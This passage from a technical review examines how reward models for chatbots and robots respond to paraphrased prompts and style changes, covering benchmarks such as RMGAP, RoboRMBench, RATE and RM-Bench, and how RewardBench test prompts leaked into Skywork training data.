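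Extra data explains only part of the penalty's effect. When the researchers used the same paraphrases as ordinary training examples, each with the original response's rating, the drop on Chat shrank from 15.3 to 12.2 points, while the penalty reduced it to 7.9. This simpler method lowered accuracy on the original items by 0.6 points on Chat and 3.1 on Chat Hard, less than the penalty did.

Wu and colleagues also tried paraphrasing prompts instead of responses during training, but this worked less well in early experiments. They give no figures or explanation. Paraphrasing prompts may work less well because the misleading cues a reward model learns, such as length and format, are mostly in the responses, so rewording the prompt does little to weaken them.

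### Effects on the chosen responses

To test whether the penalty improves output, Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses to the same prompts. They also trained a chatbot on each model's choices. Two language models, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, then compared the results. The reward model with the penalty beat the standard one in every setting, winning up to 59% of the comparisons.

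Judge models tend to favour longer responses, so the researchers repeated the comparison with pairs that differed in length by at most three tokens (short pieces of text). Llama chose the output from the model with the penalty in 52% to 58% of these cases, and Qwen in 47% to 54%. Each comparison had only 100 to 250 pairs, so chance could easily move a figure by several points, and Qwen's results are compatible with no difference. Llama's results are somewhat more favourable, but Llama is the less independent judge because it also generated the paraphrases used in training.

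### Alternatives to paraphrases in training

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) doubt that paraphrases are the best material for this kind of training. They argue that a rewrite can accidentally change the content, and that the variation it adds doesn't resemble that of real responses.

Their method, Crome, uses two other kinds of example. In the first, a language model makes a response better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. In the second, they attach two responses to an unrelated question and train the reward model to treat them as tied, which directly counters prompt-blind scoring. Neither response answers the new question, so any remaining preference must come from something like length or style.

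reWordBench was unreleased at the time, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt 23 of the transformations from the paper and from correspondence with its authors. Their results are therefore not strictly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues. In one experiment, a standard model scored 60.0% on the rebuilt test and 80.6% on RewardBench, while a model trained with Crome scored 67.9% and 85.2%. Unlike the paraphrase penalty, the method improved stability without lowering accuracy on the original items, though it also gave the model new examples of good and bad responses, which could raise accuracy by themselves.

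Srivastava and colleagues also tested a version of Crome that used paraphrases as the tied pairs. It did better than a version with no tied pairs. Using unrelated questions instead gave the highest average on RewardBench. Rewriting the worse response to match the better one's content, while keeping its original style, gave the best results on the rebuilt reWordBench.

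## RMGAP and RoboRMBench: the same request in different words

Unlike reWordBench, two test sets from 2026 reword only the request. RMGAP does this for chatbot responses and RoboRMBench for recordings of robots.

### Four answers to one question

Yangyang Zhou and Yi-Chen Li built RMGAP to test whether reward models' scores reflect the kind of answer a user wants. Most earlier test sets treat one response as better for everyone. In RMGAP, all four responses to a question should be good answers, and they differ in style.

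Zhou and Li took 5,551 prompts from seven public test sets. They removed duplicates, prompts that were not in English and prompts that gave the chatbot a role to play, which left 3,371. Language models then answered each prompt in four styles. Each style was defined by a level from 1 to 5 on five scales: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. To keep the styles distinct, the differences in level between any two had to total at least 8 out of a possible 20.

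Next, a language model read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each one, describing a situation in which that response would be the best choice. The model was instructed not to name the style outright. Language models also wrote two paraphrases of every new prompt. After the checks, 1,097 items remained, each with four responses and twelve prompts, or 13,164 prompts in all.

The published example comes from the Safety part. This part uses only harmless questions that sound dangerous, because refusals would all look alike. The four responses explain what armed robbery is:

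| Response | Style | Prompt written for it |
|---|---|---|
| Short definition | Highly formal, terse, semi-technical, strictly objective, loose | Asks for a precise definition for documents in a criminal case |
| Workshop talk | Casual, verbose, layman, highly subjective, rigorous | Asks how to explain the crime to teenagers at a community safety workshop |
| Basic explanation | Informal, moderate, layman, subjective, fragmented | Asks for just the basics, without legal jargon |
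| Legal analysis | Highly formal, verbose, layman, balanced, rigorous | Asks for a detailed analysis of the crime and its penalties |

Each response is the chosen one for its own prompt and that prompt's two paraphrases, and a rejected one for the other nine prompts. A scorer that ignores the prompt therefore can't do better than chance.

The example doesn't quite follow the rules. The workshop talk and the legal analysis differ by four levels in formality, two in objectivity and none on the other three scales, so their total difference is 6, below the required 8. The prompt for the short definition also asks for an "objective" text, and the one for the legal analysis asks for a "detailed" one, although both words are names of style levels.

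### Prompts written to fit the responses

RMGAP's prompts are somewhat artificial because they are written after the responses. The model that writes a prompt has already read the response and can include details from it. The prompt for the legal analysis mentions "constituent elements" and "various jurisdictions", and the response discusses "essential elements" and penalties that "vary by jurisdiction". None of the other three responses mentions jurisdictions, so a reward model could pick the right one by matching words. FLIP's results on RewardBench 2 show how well this kind of matching can work.

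A prompt can also fit its response poorly. The same prompt asks about the methods robbers typically use and society's reasons for severe penalties, and the response says very little about either. The label for the short definition is debatable. Someone drafting legal documents might well prefer the legal analysis, which states that the robber must intend to take the property, a requirement the short definition leaves out.

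Styles don't always match their names either. Responses written to be "terse" average 528 tokens, about half the length of the "verbose" ones. Some of the terse responses are stories or long solutions, but a user who wanted a brief answer might not be satisfied with any of the four responses.

Still, because the prompts were written last, nobody had to ask a model for a bad response, as Malik and colleagues did for some of the errors in RewardBench 2, so there is no deliberate mistake for a reward model to detect. Whether a response suits a prompt also doesn't depend on which was written first. The labels are sound if people who would send these prompts would choose the intended responses, and checking that requires human judgment.

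Zhou and Li raise a related concern themselves. Language models wrote every prompt and response in the finished set. Although the builders used seven models, the texts may share patterns that human writing lacks. Some of the starting prompts came from real users, but the test doesn't include them in their original form. It is unclear whether reward models would rank the same way on text from real people.

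### How Zhou and Li checked the items

Two judge models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Next-80B, graded the responses and prompts from 1 to 10. When they disagreed on whether an item passed, GPT-5.1 decided. The four responses needed scores of at least 7 for average quality, variety of style and agreement in content. The four prompts needed average scores of at least 7 for quality, for how strongly they favoured the intended response, and for how well they matched its content.

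An item can pass with one weak prompt because the prompts' scores are averaged. If three prompts score 8 for favouring the intended response and the fourth scores 4, the average is 7, which is enough to pass.

The judges' instructions also named the response each prompt was supposed to favour. Agreeing with that choice is easier than picking the response out of four. DeepSeek-V3.2 helped to approve the prompts, but when Zhou and Li later had it rank the responses without this information, it put the intended one first for only 46.75% of the prompts. The ranking instructions may explain part of the gap, since they asked for accurate answers that address the query "comprehensively" and didn't mention style. But the result also suggests that many prompts favour their intended response less clearly than the grades imply. LLMBar's check was stricter, because its two annotators didn't know the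 labels.

Zhou and Li required each paraphrase to have an embedding similarity of at least 0.70 to the prompt, but this check can miss changes of meaning. Paraphrasing is also riskier here than in the ocean example, because a prompt's tone can be a clue to the style the user wants. The prompt for the basic explanation begins "Hey, could you explain armed robbery", while both of its paraphrases begin "Please describe". The paraphrases ask for the same thing but lose the casual tone that helped to justify an informal response, so a slightly lower score for that response isn't obviously a mistake by the reward model.

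A program checked the final answers to mathematics questions and ran the code against tests. Zhou and Li also discarded Safety items that contained a refusal. About a third of the 3,371 starting prompts led to a finished item, but only 222 of the 1,381 Safety prompts did.

Finally, they inspected a random 20% of the items (about 219) by hand. They don't report how many had errors or how accurately humans perform the task. This makes the results harder to judge than those on Contrast Instructions, because some apparent failures could be reasonable disagreements with the labels.

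### What the reward models got right

Zhou and Li tested 24 combinations of model and scoring method. Eight used ordinary reward models. Most of the others used general language models, which they asked to rate each response out of 10, rank all four responses, or answer yes or no to whether a response was good. For the yes-or-no answers, the score was the probability the model gave to "YES".

| Model | Scoring method | Pair accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy | Ranking consistency |
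|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | | 50% | 25% | 0.17% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B | Full ranking | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Qwen3-235B | Mark out of 10 | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Full ranking | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mark out of 10 | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes-or-no verdict | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
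| Qwen2.5-7B | Full ranking | 58.23% | 36.84% | 1.64% |

Different models had the highest pair accuracy (69.97%) and the highest best-of-4 accuracy (49.27%). The Skywork model, with 8 billion parameters, did about as well as a language model with 235 billion. None of the 24 combinations uses one of the leading closed models, so the results don't show how well the strongest judges of 2026 would do.

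The two kinds of accuracy together show how far off the Skywork model is when it fails to rank the right response first. For each prompt, the right response is compared with three wrong ones, and the model gets 30% of these comparisons wrong, or 0.9 per prompt on average. All of these errors fall on the 51% of prompts where it doesn't rank the right response first. On those prompts, it ranks an average of about 1.8 wrong responses above the right one (0.9 / 0.51), so in many cases it prefers more than one wrong response.

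The Skywork model did worst in Reasoning, where it got 65.85% of pairs right, compared with 73.24% in Safety. Zhou and Li suggest that mathematical solutions and code leave less room for differences in style. Most of the general language models did worst in Writing, perhaps because its responses are the longest.

Whole-number marks out of 10 often tie, and the accuracy formula counts every tie as a miss because it requires the correct response to score strictly higher. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B scored 30.00% on pairs and 9.59% on best-of-4, both well below chance. Ties probably explain much of this. A judge that gave every response an 8 would get 0%, even though it never preferred a wrong response.

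### Ranking consistency

RMGAP has 4,388 groups of three prompts, each made of one prompt and its two paraphrases. If π(*p*) is the order in which a model ranks the four responses under prompt *p*, a group counts as consistent when

$$\pi(p_1) = \pi(p_2) = \pi(p_3)$$

Ranking consistency is the share of groups that pass. Four responses can stand in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If a model ranks at random, the order under the second prompt matches the first with probability 1/24, and so does the order under the third. The chance that all three agree is

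$$\frac{1}{24} \times \frac{1}{24} = \frac{1}{576} \approx 0.17\%$$

The Skywork model's 57.95% is therefore far above chance, although some change in wording still altered its ranking in 42% of the groups.

A user may still have received the same response in some of those cases. Suppose a reward model gives the four responses scores of 2.0, 0.6, 0.5 and −1.0, and a paraphrase swaps the two in the middle. Best-of-N sampling still picks the same response, but the group fails. RMGAP doesn't define a correct order for the three rejected responses, so the measure penalises changes that may not matter. The share of groups in which the top response stays the same would be a more practical measure.

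When asked for a full ranking, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 1.64%. Zhou and Li attribute this to the difficulty of choosing among 24 orders in one step, which makes the judge sensitive to small changes in the prompt. They also shuffled the four responses randomly before showing them to the judge, to reduce the effect of position. If each wording had its own shuffle, a judge that favours certain positions would change its ranking even without a paraphrase. Running the identical prompt three times with different shuffles would separate the two effects, but they report no such control. These rankings are unreliable, but the wording may not be the cause.

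The same language model reached 34.58% with yes-or-no verdicts, which score each response separately and involve no shuffling. Changing the scoring method evidently helped more than increasing model size, since Qwen3-235B still reached only 16.34% when it gave full rankings.

A model can also have high consistency because it gives the prompt little weight. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the change in each response's probability during training can serve as a score. The two DPO models in the test had consistencies of 56% and 59%, about the same as the Skywork model, but their pair accuracies were only 54% and 55%. In a crossed set, accuracy this close to 50% means a model's rankings hardly followed the change from one style of request to another. Giving the prompt little weight is therefore probably a large part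 of why the DPO models were steady under paraphrase.

### Robot recordings with reworded instructions

A robot reward model scores how well a robot has carried out an instruction, using a recording of the attempt. Many of these models are vision-language models, which take both images and text. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards*, introduced RoboRMBench to test whether rewording the instruction changes the scores. It has 2,390 recordings of real robots, each labeled with how far the robot got with the task, and 21,673 paraphrases of the instructions, or about nine per recording.

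Here the score itself should stay the same, not just the order of two responses, because rewording the instruction doesn't change the recording. If the robot completed 60% of the task under the original instruction, it also completed 60% under every paraphrase, so a model that gives 60% for one wording and 30% for another must have at least one score wrong.

The three kinds of paraphrase are vocabulary changes, sentence structure changes, and "action-goal" rewrites, which presumably switch between an action and its intended result. "Put the mug on the plate" might become "Place the mug on the dish", "The plate is where the mug should go" or "Make sure the mug ends up on the plate."

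Changing a noun is riskier in an instruction to a robot than in one to a chatbot. If a plate and a shallow bowl are on the table, "dish" could mean either, so a paraphrase that uses it may no longer ask for the same thing. Whether two instructions are equivalent can therefore depend on the scene, and comparing only the texts would miss this. Jeung and colleagues describe all of their paraphrases as verified.

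In RoboRMBench, both proprietary and open vision-language models often changed their scores when the task was reworded, sometimes enough to turn the same recording from a failure into a success. The changes grew as the paraphrases moved further from the original. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned explicitly before answering were reliably more consistent. A robot that learned from such scores could receive different rewards for identical movements, depending on how someone phrased the task.

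### Why trained reward models were steadier

Models trained specifically to score robots were much more stable, which Jeung and colleagues link to training on actual recordings. For example, *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a model trained on a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including failed attempts. The model, Robometer, estimates progress in every frame, judges whether the task has succeeded and compares pairs of recordings.

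*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model, RoboReward, which grades a finished attempt from 1 to 5. Its training data includes recordings cut short, which teach it to give partial credit, and recordings paired with instructions for a different task.

This kind of training gives a model many examples of each level of progress. A general vision-language model has not been trained this way on a particular scale, so it probably relies more on the request for what a score should mean. Small changes in wording would then affect its scores more.

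A coarse scale can also make a model look steady, because with only five grades, rounding may hide a small shift caused by a paraphrase. Liang, Lin and colleagues found a similar effect in a test of progress over time, where RoboReward's grade stayed the same through about three quarters of the changes in the recordings.

Some trained models may be stable under paraphrase because they pay too little attention to the instruction. A scorer that only measured elapsed time would give the same score however the instruction was worded. Liang, Lin and colleagues included such a scorer as a control. It got a perfect 1.000, higher than any real model's score, on a common measure that checks whether scores rise with time in successful recordings.

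RoboRMBench also includes a test that changes what the prompt asks for. Models score the same moment in a recording under the full instruction and under a narrower one that the robot has already completed. For example, a robot that has put one of two cans in a box has finished moving that can but is only halfway through moving both, so the narrower instruction should get the higher score. General vision-language models that saw the recording in sequence scored the narrower instruction higher in most cases. Several trained models, including the Robo-Dopamine family and SOLE-R1, did so in fewer than half. A model that misses this difference could easily pass a paraphrase test without understanding the instruction.

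But inattention probably isn't the whole explanation. Trained models lowered their scores more often than general ones did when a robot put an object in the wrong place, and Robometer was among the best at this. Detecting such an error requires comparing the recording with the instruction, because the movement itself looks like progress. Still, no trained model detected more than half of these errors.

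The remaining errors can affect what a robot learns. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite *CriticHack* (2026), which found that training a robot against a fixed reward model can raise its success rate but also make it handle the wrong object more often. A paraphrase test wouldn't reveal this weakness because every paraphrase names the same object, so a test would need an instruction that names a different one.

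## RATE and RM-Bench: unintended changes made by the rewriter

When a language model rewrites a text to change one property, it usually changes others as well. In one experiment, GPT-4o had to rewrite a film review full of typos, beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", so that it no longer started with a vowel. It did so, but it also corrected every typo. A reward model scored the original −7.6 and the rewrite −5.6. The typos probably explain the whole difference, but the two scores alone would suggest that the reward model gives lower scores to texts that start with a vowel.

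The example comes from *RATE*, in which Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) present a method for measuring how much a reward model's scores depend on one property of a response, such as length or sentiment. They had GPT-4o rewrite the review a second time so that it started with a vowel again. The second rewrite begins "It was great to see", has no typos, and also scored −5.6. Both rewrites contain the same corrections, so comparing them correctly shows that the first letter made no difference to the score.

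### The estimator

Let *w* be 1 if a response has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let Re(*y*, *w*) be the rewriter's version of response *y* with the property set to *w*. The naive method takes the average score of the responses with the property and subtracts the average score of those without it:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} r(x_i,y_i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} r(x_i,y_i)$$

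This also counts the effect of anything that tends to accompany the property in the data. Comparing each response with a single rewrite avoids that problem but adds the effect of the rewriter's corrections. RATE compares the first rewrite with the second:

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} r(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)) - r(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)) & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\ r(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)) - r(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0)) & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

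The estimate is the average of δ over all responses. The score of the original response doesn't appear in it at all.

Suppose a reward model gives every text 3 points, adds 1 if the text is long and subtracts 2 if it has typos. The true effect of length is therefore 1. The data contain a long text without typos and a short one with typos, and the rewriter always corrects typos:

| Text | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
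|---|---|---|---|
| Long, no typos | 4 | 3 (short) | 4 (long) |
| Short, with typos | 1 | 4 (long) | 3 (short) |

The naive method gives 4 − 1 = 3. With a single rewrite, the differences are 4 − 3 = 1 and 4 − 1 = 3, which average 2. RATE gets 4 − 3 = 1 for both texts, which is correct.

The cancellation depends on two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the change, so that GPT-4o is as likely to fix typos when it lengthens a text as when it shortens one. The other is that the side effects contribute to the score separately from everything else:

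$$r = a(x,w,z) + b(x,\xi)$$

Here *z* stands for everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and ξ for what it may change by accident. If both assumptions hold, the expected difference between the two rewrites is

$$a(x,1,z) + \mathbb{E}[b(x,\xi)] - a(x,0,z) - \mathbb{E}[b(x,\xi)] = a(x,1,z) - a(x,0,z)$$

The rewriter's mistakes can vary from one rewrite to the next, as long as their average effect is the same in both directions. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is then correct on average and that its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

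### Tests with known answers

To test RATE, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel. A review's first letter should have almost no effect on a reward model's score. As the share of misspelled words rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of this effect became increasingly negative, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

Two reviews from the version with typos in 30% of the words show the pattern. The one quoted above scored −7.6 originally and −5.6 after each of the two rewrites. The other, which starts with a consonant and has no added typos, scored −5.2 originally, then −5.2 and −5.1 after the rewrites. For this pair, the naive effect of starting with a vowel is −2.4, the single-rewrite effect is −1.0 and the RATE effect is −0.05.

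In another test, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, because length should hardly affect its output. They selected reviews so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose in steps from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate changed a great deal and the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, but RATE's hardly moved. A single rewrite isn't always much worse, though. When they measured the effect of helpfulness while making helpful responses increasingly complex, both rewriting methods gave fairly steady results.

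Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to three well-known reward models. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The researchers suggest that the much-discussed preference for long responses may result mainly from naive measurement.

The paper prints eight randomly chosen texts from the length experiment, with their scores. The longer version scores 0.019 higher on average when each original is compared with its first rewrite, but only 0.002 higher when the two rewrites are compared. Eight texts are too few for a reliable estimate, but one of them shows how the difference can arise. A forum post about early shooter games, written in lower case, scored 0.117, and its longer, tidier rewrite scored 0.155. When GPT-4o shortened that rewrite, it still scored 0.147, so most of the gain came from tidying.

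### When the errors don't cancel

A rewriter might add factual errors when it lengthens a text but not when it shortens one. RATE would then attribute the resulting drop in score to length. The method's assumption that separate effects on the score add up may also fail, for instance if a reward model penalises typos more heavily in formal texts than in casual ones.

Changing a property can also change the meaning, which is a harder problem. In the sentiment experiment, GPT-4o made a description of a criminal justice degree negative by changing what graduates are "able to" do into what they are "unable to" do. The reward model's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. The score may have fallen because the tone was negative or because the text was now false. A second rewrite can't separate these explanations, because it restores both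 the tone and the truth.

*Compared to What?* (2026) argues that no edit can change only one property, because the property always has to be expressed in words. It proposes checking whether an edit has a larger effect than harmless rewording does. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies biases in judge models, similarly concludes that rewrites can be imperfect as long as the accidental changes have a small effect compared with the intended change.

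Some texts don't have the property that the rewriter is supposed to change. For example, a neutral question about folding clothes has no clear sentiment, and two rewrites turned it into a question about folding them so that they are "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples to find such cases and avoided datasets where they were common.

RATE also does not determine whether an effect it measures is a fault in the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses the same rewriting procedure to exaggerate features such as jargon, then compares the reward model's choices with those of a majority of people. If people also prefer less jargon, it is reasonable for the reward model to score jargon lower.

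### RM-Bench: every style against every other

RATE removes the effects of the rewriter's unintended changes by calculation. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, instead gave the right and wrong responses the same set of styles. Their introductory example is about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. A reward model gave the correct answer a score of 4.48 and gave 4.47 to an answer that differed only in saying "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

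RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts: 129 in chat, 441 in safety, 529 in mathematics and 228 in code. For the chat prompts, GPT-4o wrote the right responses and was then instructed to write versions with factual errors. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled several GPT-4o answers and picked one right and one wrong, so those errors are natural. Both responses come from the same model, except on 284 harmful safety prompts, where an uncensored version of Llama wrote the harmful response.

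GPT-4o's usual style is detailed, with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Liu and colleagues had it remove the formatting from each response and then summarise the plain version. Each response now exists in three styles, which can be numbered by how much they offer on the surface: 1 for concise, 2 for detailed and 3 for detailed with Markdown. Comparing every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt. If *A*ᵢⱼ is the pair accuracy with the chosen response in style *i* and the rejected one in style *j*, the three measures are

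$$\text{easy} = \frac{A_{21}+A_{31}+A_{32}}{3}, \qquad \text{normal} = \frac{A_{11}+A_{22}+A_{33}}{3}, \qquad \text{hard} = \frac{A_{12}+A_{13}+A_{23}}{3}$$

The right response has the richer style in the easy pairs, and the wrong one does in the hard pairs. A scorer that only prefers richer style would get 100% on easy, 0% on hard and, by guessing, 50% on normal, for an average of 50%. Averaging the three therefore protects against a style-only scorer in the same way that crossing prompts and responses protects against a scorer that ignores the prompt.

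RM-Bench controls only for the styles that its builders varied. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks among the features that can raise scores, and RM-Bench doesn't control for those. It also doesn't fully control for length. In the chat part, the detailed wrong responses average 406 tokens and the right ones 351, perhaps because GPT-4o wrote more when it had to add errors. A reward model that gives shorter text higher scores could therefore do better on the benchmark, even in the normal pairs. The summaries average only 40 tokens, so they might omit the sentence that contained the error.

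### From 70% to 96%

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer that only prefers richer style | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| CDRRM-14B | 90.9% | 88.6% | 83.4% | 87.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

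The first three models are from the original 2024 evaluation, which the first Skywork model led. That model scored 74.7% when the styles matched but 46.6% on the hard pairs, which is below chance, because its bias toward rich style outweighed the difference in content. On the hard pairs, it scored only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did better when the right response was plainer.

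The best models have since improved a lot. The last row, from a comparison in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), shows a 2025 model whose gap between easy and hard pairs is 4 points, compared with 42 for its 2024 predecessor. *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives a judge model written evaluation procedures, reached an average of 91.5%. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a few specific criteria for each comparison before a judge decides, and reached 87.6%.

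Newer models don't always score higher. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.8% and 68.1% for two new models with 8 billion parameters, and 71.7% for an older model, FsfairX. FsfairX scored 67.0% in the original paper, so differences of a few points between papers may mean little.

The three measures can also show what kind of improvement a model has made. *Patterning in Practice* tested a bias-reduction method that raised hard accuracy from 42.4% to 52.6% but lowered easy accuracy from 87.6% to 82.0%. Normal accuracy hardly changed, going from 70.6% to 71.2%. The method had evidently weakened the model's preference for rich style without making it much better at judging content. The newer Skywork model improved on all three measures.

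Reward models that score higher on RM-Bench may also produce better chatbots, but the evidence in the original paper is limited. Liu and colleagues compared the scores of four reward models with the performance of chatbots trained on them. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, the correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench. With so few models, even the higher correlation could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

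### Reward models can recognise machine-written text

Builders can control visible features such as length and formatting, but reward models also respond to whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024), in *ReMoDetect*, used an ordinary reward model, with no extra training, to tell GPT-4's stories from human ones. It reached an AUROC of 92.8%, which means a randomly chosen GPT-4 story had a 92.8% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen human story. They explain that developers train chatbots to produce text that reward models score highly, so their text ends up scoring higher than human writing. Further training for detection raised the AUROC to 98.8%.

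Later work on detection fits this explanation. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), a detector that doesn't use reward scores correctly classified 97.33% of texts for a model without preference training and all texts for models trained with DPO. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) extends Lee and colleagues' idea to rewards derived from a language model's own probabilities.

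People often don't share models' preference for machine-written text, so better quality may not explain it. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment in which five language models chose between product descriptions written by people and by models. All five chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people found human and machine stories largely equal in quality, but a judge model gave every machine story a perfect score on several measures. Both studies tested judge models rather than reward models, but ReMoDetect found that reward models also favour machine-written text.

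Using different models to rewrite and judge may not help much. Żatuchin found that the five models favoured their own text over other models' text by only 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. All five date from 2024 or earlier, and other studies he cites found advantages of 3 to 12 points for text from the same model family. Even so, the shared preference for machine-written text was much larger. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that judges prefer machine summaries more strongly when these share fewer words with the human ones, so extensive rewriting is probably riskier than light editing.

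### Rewriting only one side of a pair

Suppose a reward model scores a right response 1 point higher than a wrong one when the same person wrote both, and that a rewriter's polish adds 2 points, as it did for the film review. If a builder rewrites only the wrong response, that response leads by 1 point and the reward model appears to fail. If the builder rewrites only the right response, it leads by 3 points, and even a model that can't tell right from wrong would pass. If the builder rewrites both, the right response leads by 1 point again. When only one response is rewritten, adding more pairs doesn't help, because the same bias affects every pair.

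A reward model can learn the wrong thing when a language model has rewritten only one response in each training pair. In *StoryAlign* (2026), the chosen responses were originally human stories, and the rejected ones were versions that a language model had deliberately made worse. A reward model trained on these pairs averaged less than 30% on the paper's own test. *StoryAlign* suggests that the reward model had learned to recognise surface differences between human and machine writing instead of judging the stories. In the final data, each chosen story is a language model's continuation of a human opening.

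The same weakness affects tests. Part of the data in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) pairs 280 paragraphs by well-known authors with imitations by two language models and always counts the author's paragraph as better. A detector of machine writing could get all 560 pairs right without judging literary quality, and a reward model that prefers machine-written text would do badly even if it could tell good prose from bad.

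In RewardMATH, the mathematics test mentioned earlier, GPT-4 rewrote only the correct solution. If the more polished wording affected the scores, it probably raised them, so one-sided rewriting probably doesn't explain the low results.

The simplest remedy is to pass both responses through the same rewriter with the same instructions, even if only one needs changing. This reduces the problem but may not remove it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) rewrote competing answers into a single style. According to Żatuchin, this reduced judges' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) paraphrased its responses as a check and found that reward models could still tell the chosen ones from the rejected ones. Another risk is that a rewriter that corrects typos without being asked may also correct the error in a wrong response.

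Rewording only the prompt is safer because both responses answer the same new prompt. If the tidier wording raises both scores equally, the effect cancels. The problem returns when builders generate only the rejected responses from altered prompts, as in RewardBench 2's Focus part. Builders could apply RATE's idea by having the rewriter paraphrase the original prompt and generating the chosen response from the paraphrase, so that all the responses answer prompts in the rewriter's wording.

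## Leaked prompts: the Skywork training data and RewardBench

In 2024, some of RewardBench's prompts turned up in the training data of leading reward models, apparently by accident. Removing them had an unexpected effect.

### How test prompts reached the training data

In September 2024, Skywork AI released a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, and a reward model trained on it ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard. The leaderboard's maintainers then found that about 5,000 of the training prompts overlapped with the test. One maintainer, Nathan Lambert, published the evidence online under the username natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

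Most of the overlapping prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset whose prompts were written by Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. Chatbots learn from conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins. In the Magpie method, a chatbot receives only the marker that opens the user's turn, so it writes a user's message. Repeating this many times produces a large set of prompts.

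Lambert had not expected prompts made this way to match a test, and suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the matching prompts. This could have happened through Alpaca, a popular training set that supplied some of the LLMBar prompts RewardBench reuses. If Meta trained Llama on Alpaca, the model could have memorised those prompts and repeated them when it was supposed to invent new ones.

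The Alpaca route can explain only a small part of the overlap. In Lambert's breakdown, 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts match something in the Skywork data, but only 36 of these belong to LLMBar. Another 233 are mathematics problems and 297 are coding problems. The coding matches are probably about 50 problems counted six times, because RewardBench uses the same problems in six programming languages and each language has about 50 matches. The mathematics and code come from well-known public datasets, and Meta may have trained on those or on copies from the web. Lambert cautions that the exact origin of each prompt still needs investigation.

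### Matching runs of words

Lambert's program splits every prompt into runs of 7 to 13 consecutive words, usually called n-grams. Two prompts match if they have at least one run in common. Every longer run contains runs of seven words, so seven shared words in a row are enough. The longer runs only raise a score that ranks the matches. If two prompts share one passage of *L* words, with *L* at least 13, the score is

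$$\sum_{n=7}^{13} (L - n + 1) = 7L - 63$$

The strongest match is a long prompt that begins "We're gonna play a game." Its score of 2,128 is what a shared passage of 313 words would give. Two other published matches score 350 and 294, equivalent to passages of 59 and 51 words. A model can't produce matches this long by coincidence, so it must have been trained on the text.

Short matches are much weaker evidence. The phrase "Your task is to come up with" has seven words, so any two prompts that contain it count as a match, even if the rest of their text differs.

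Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI ran the maintainers' program on four training collections:

| Training collection | Matching training prompts | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.1 | 5,402 | 673 (23%) |
| Skywork v0.2 | 445 | 460 (15%) |
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 (27%) |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 (13%) |

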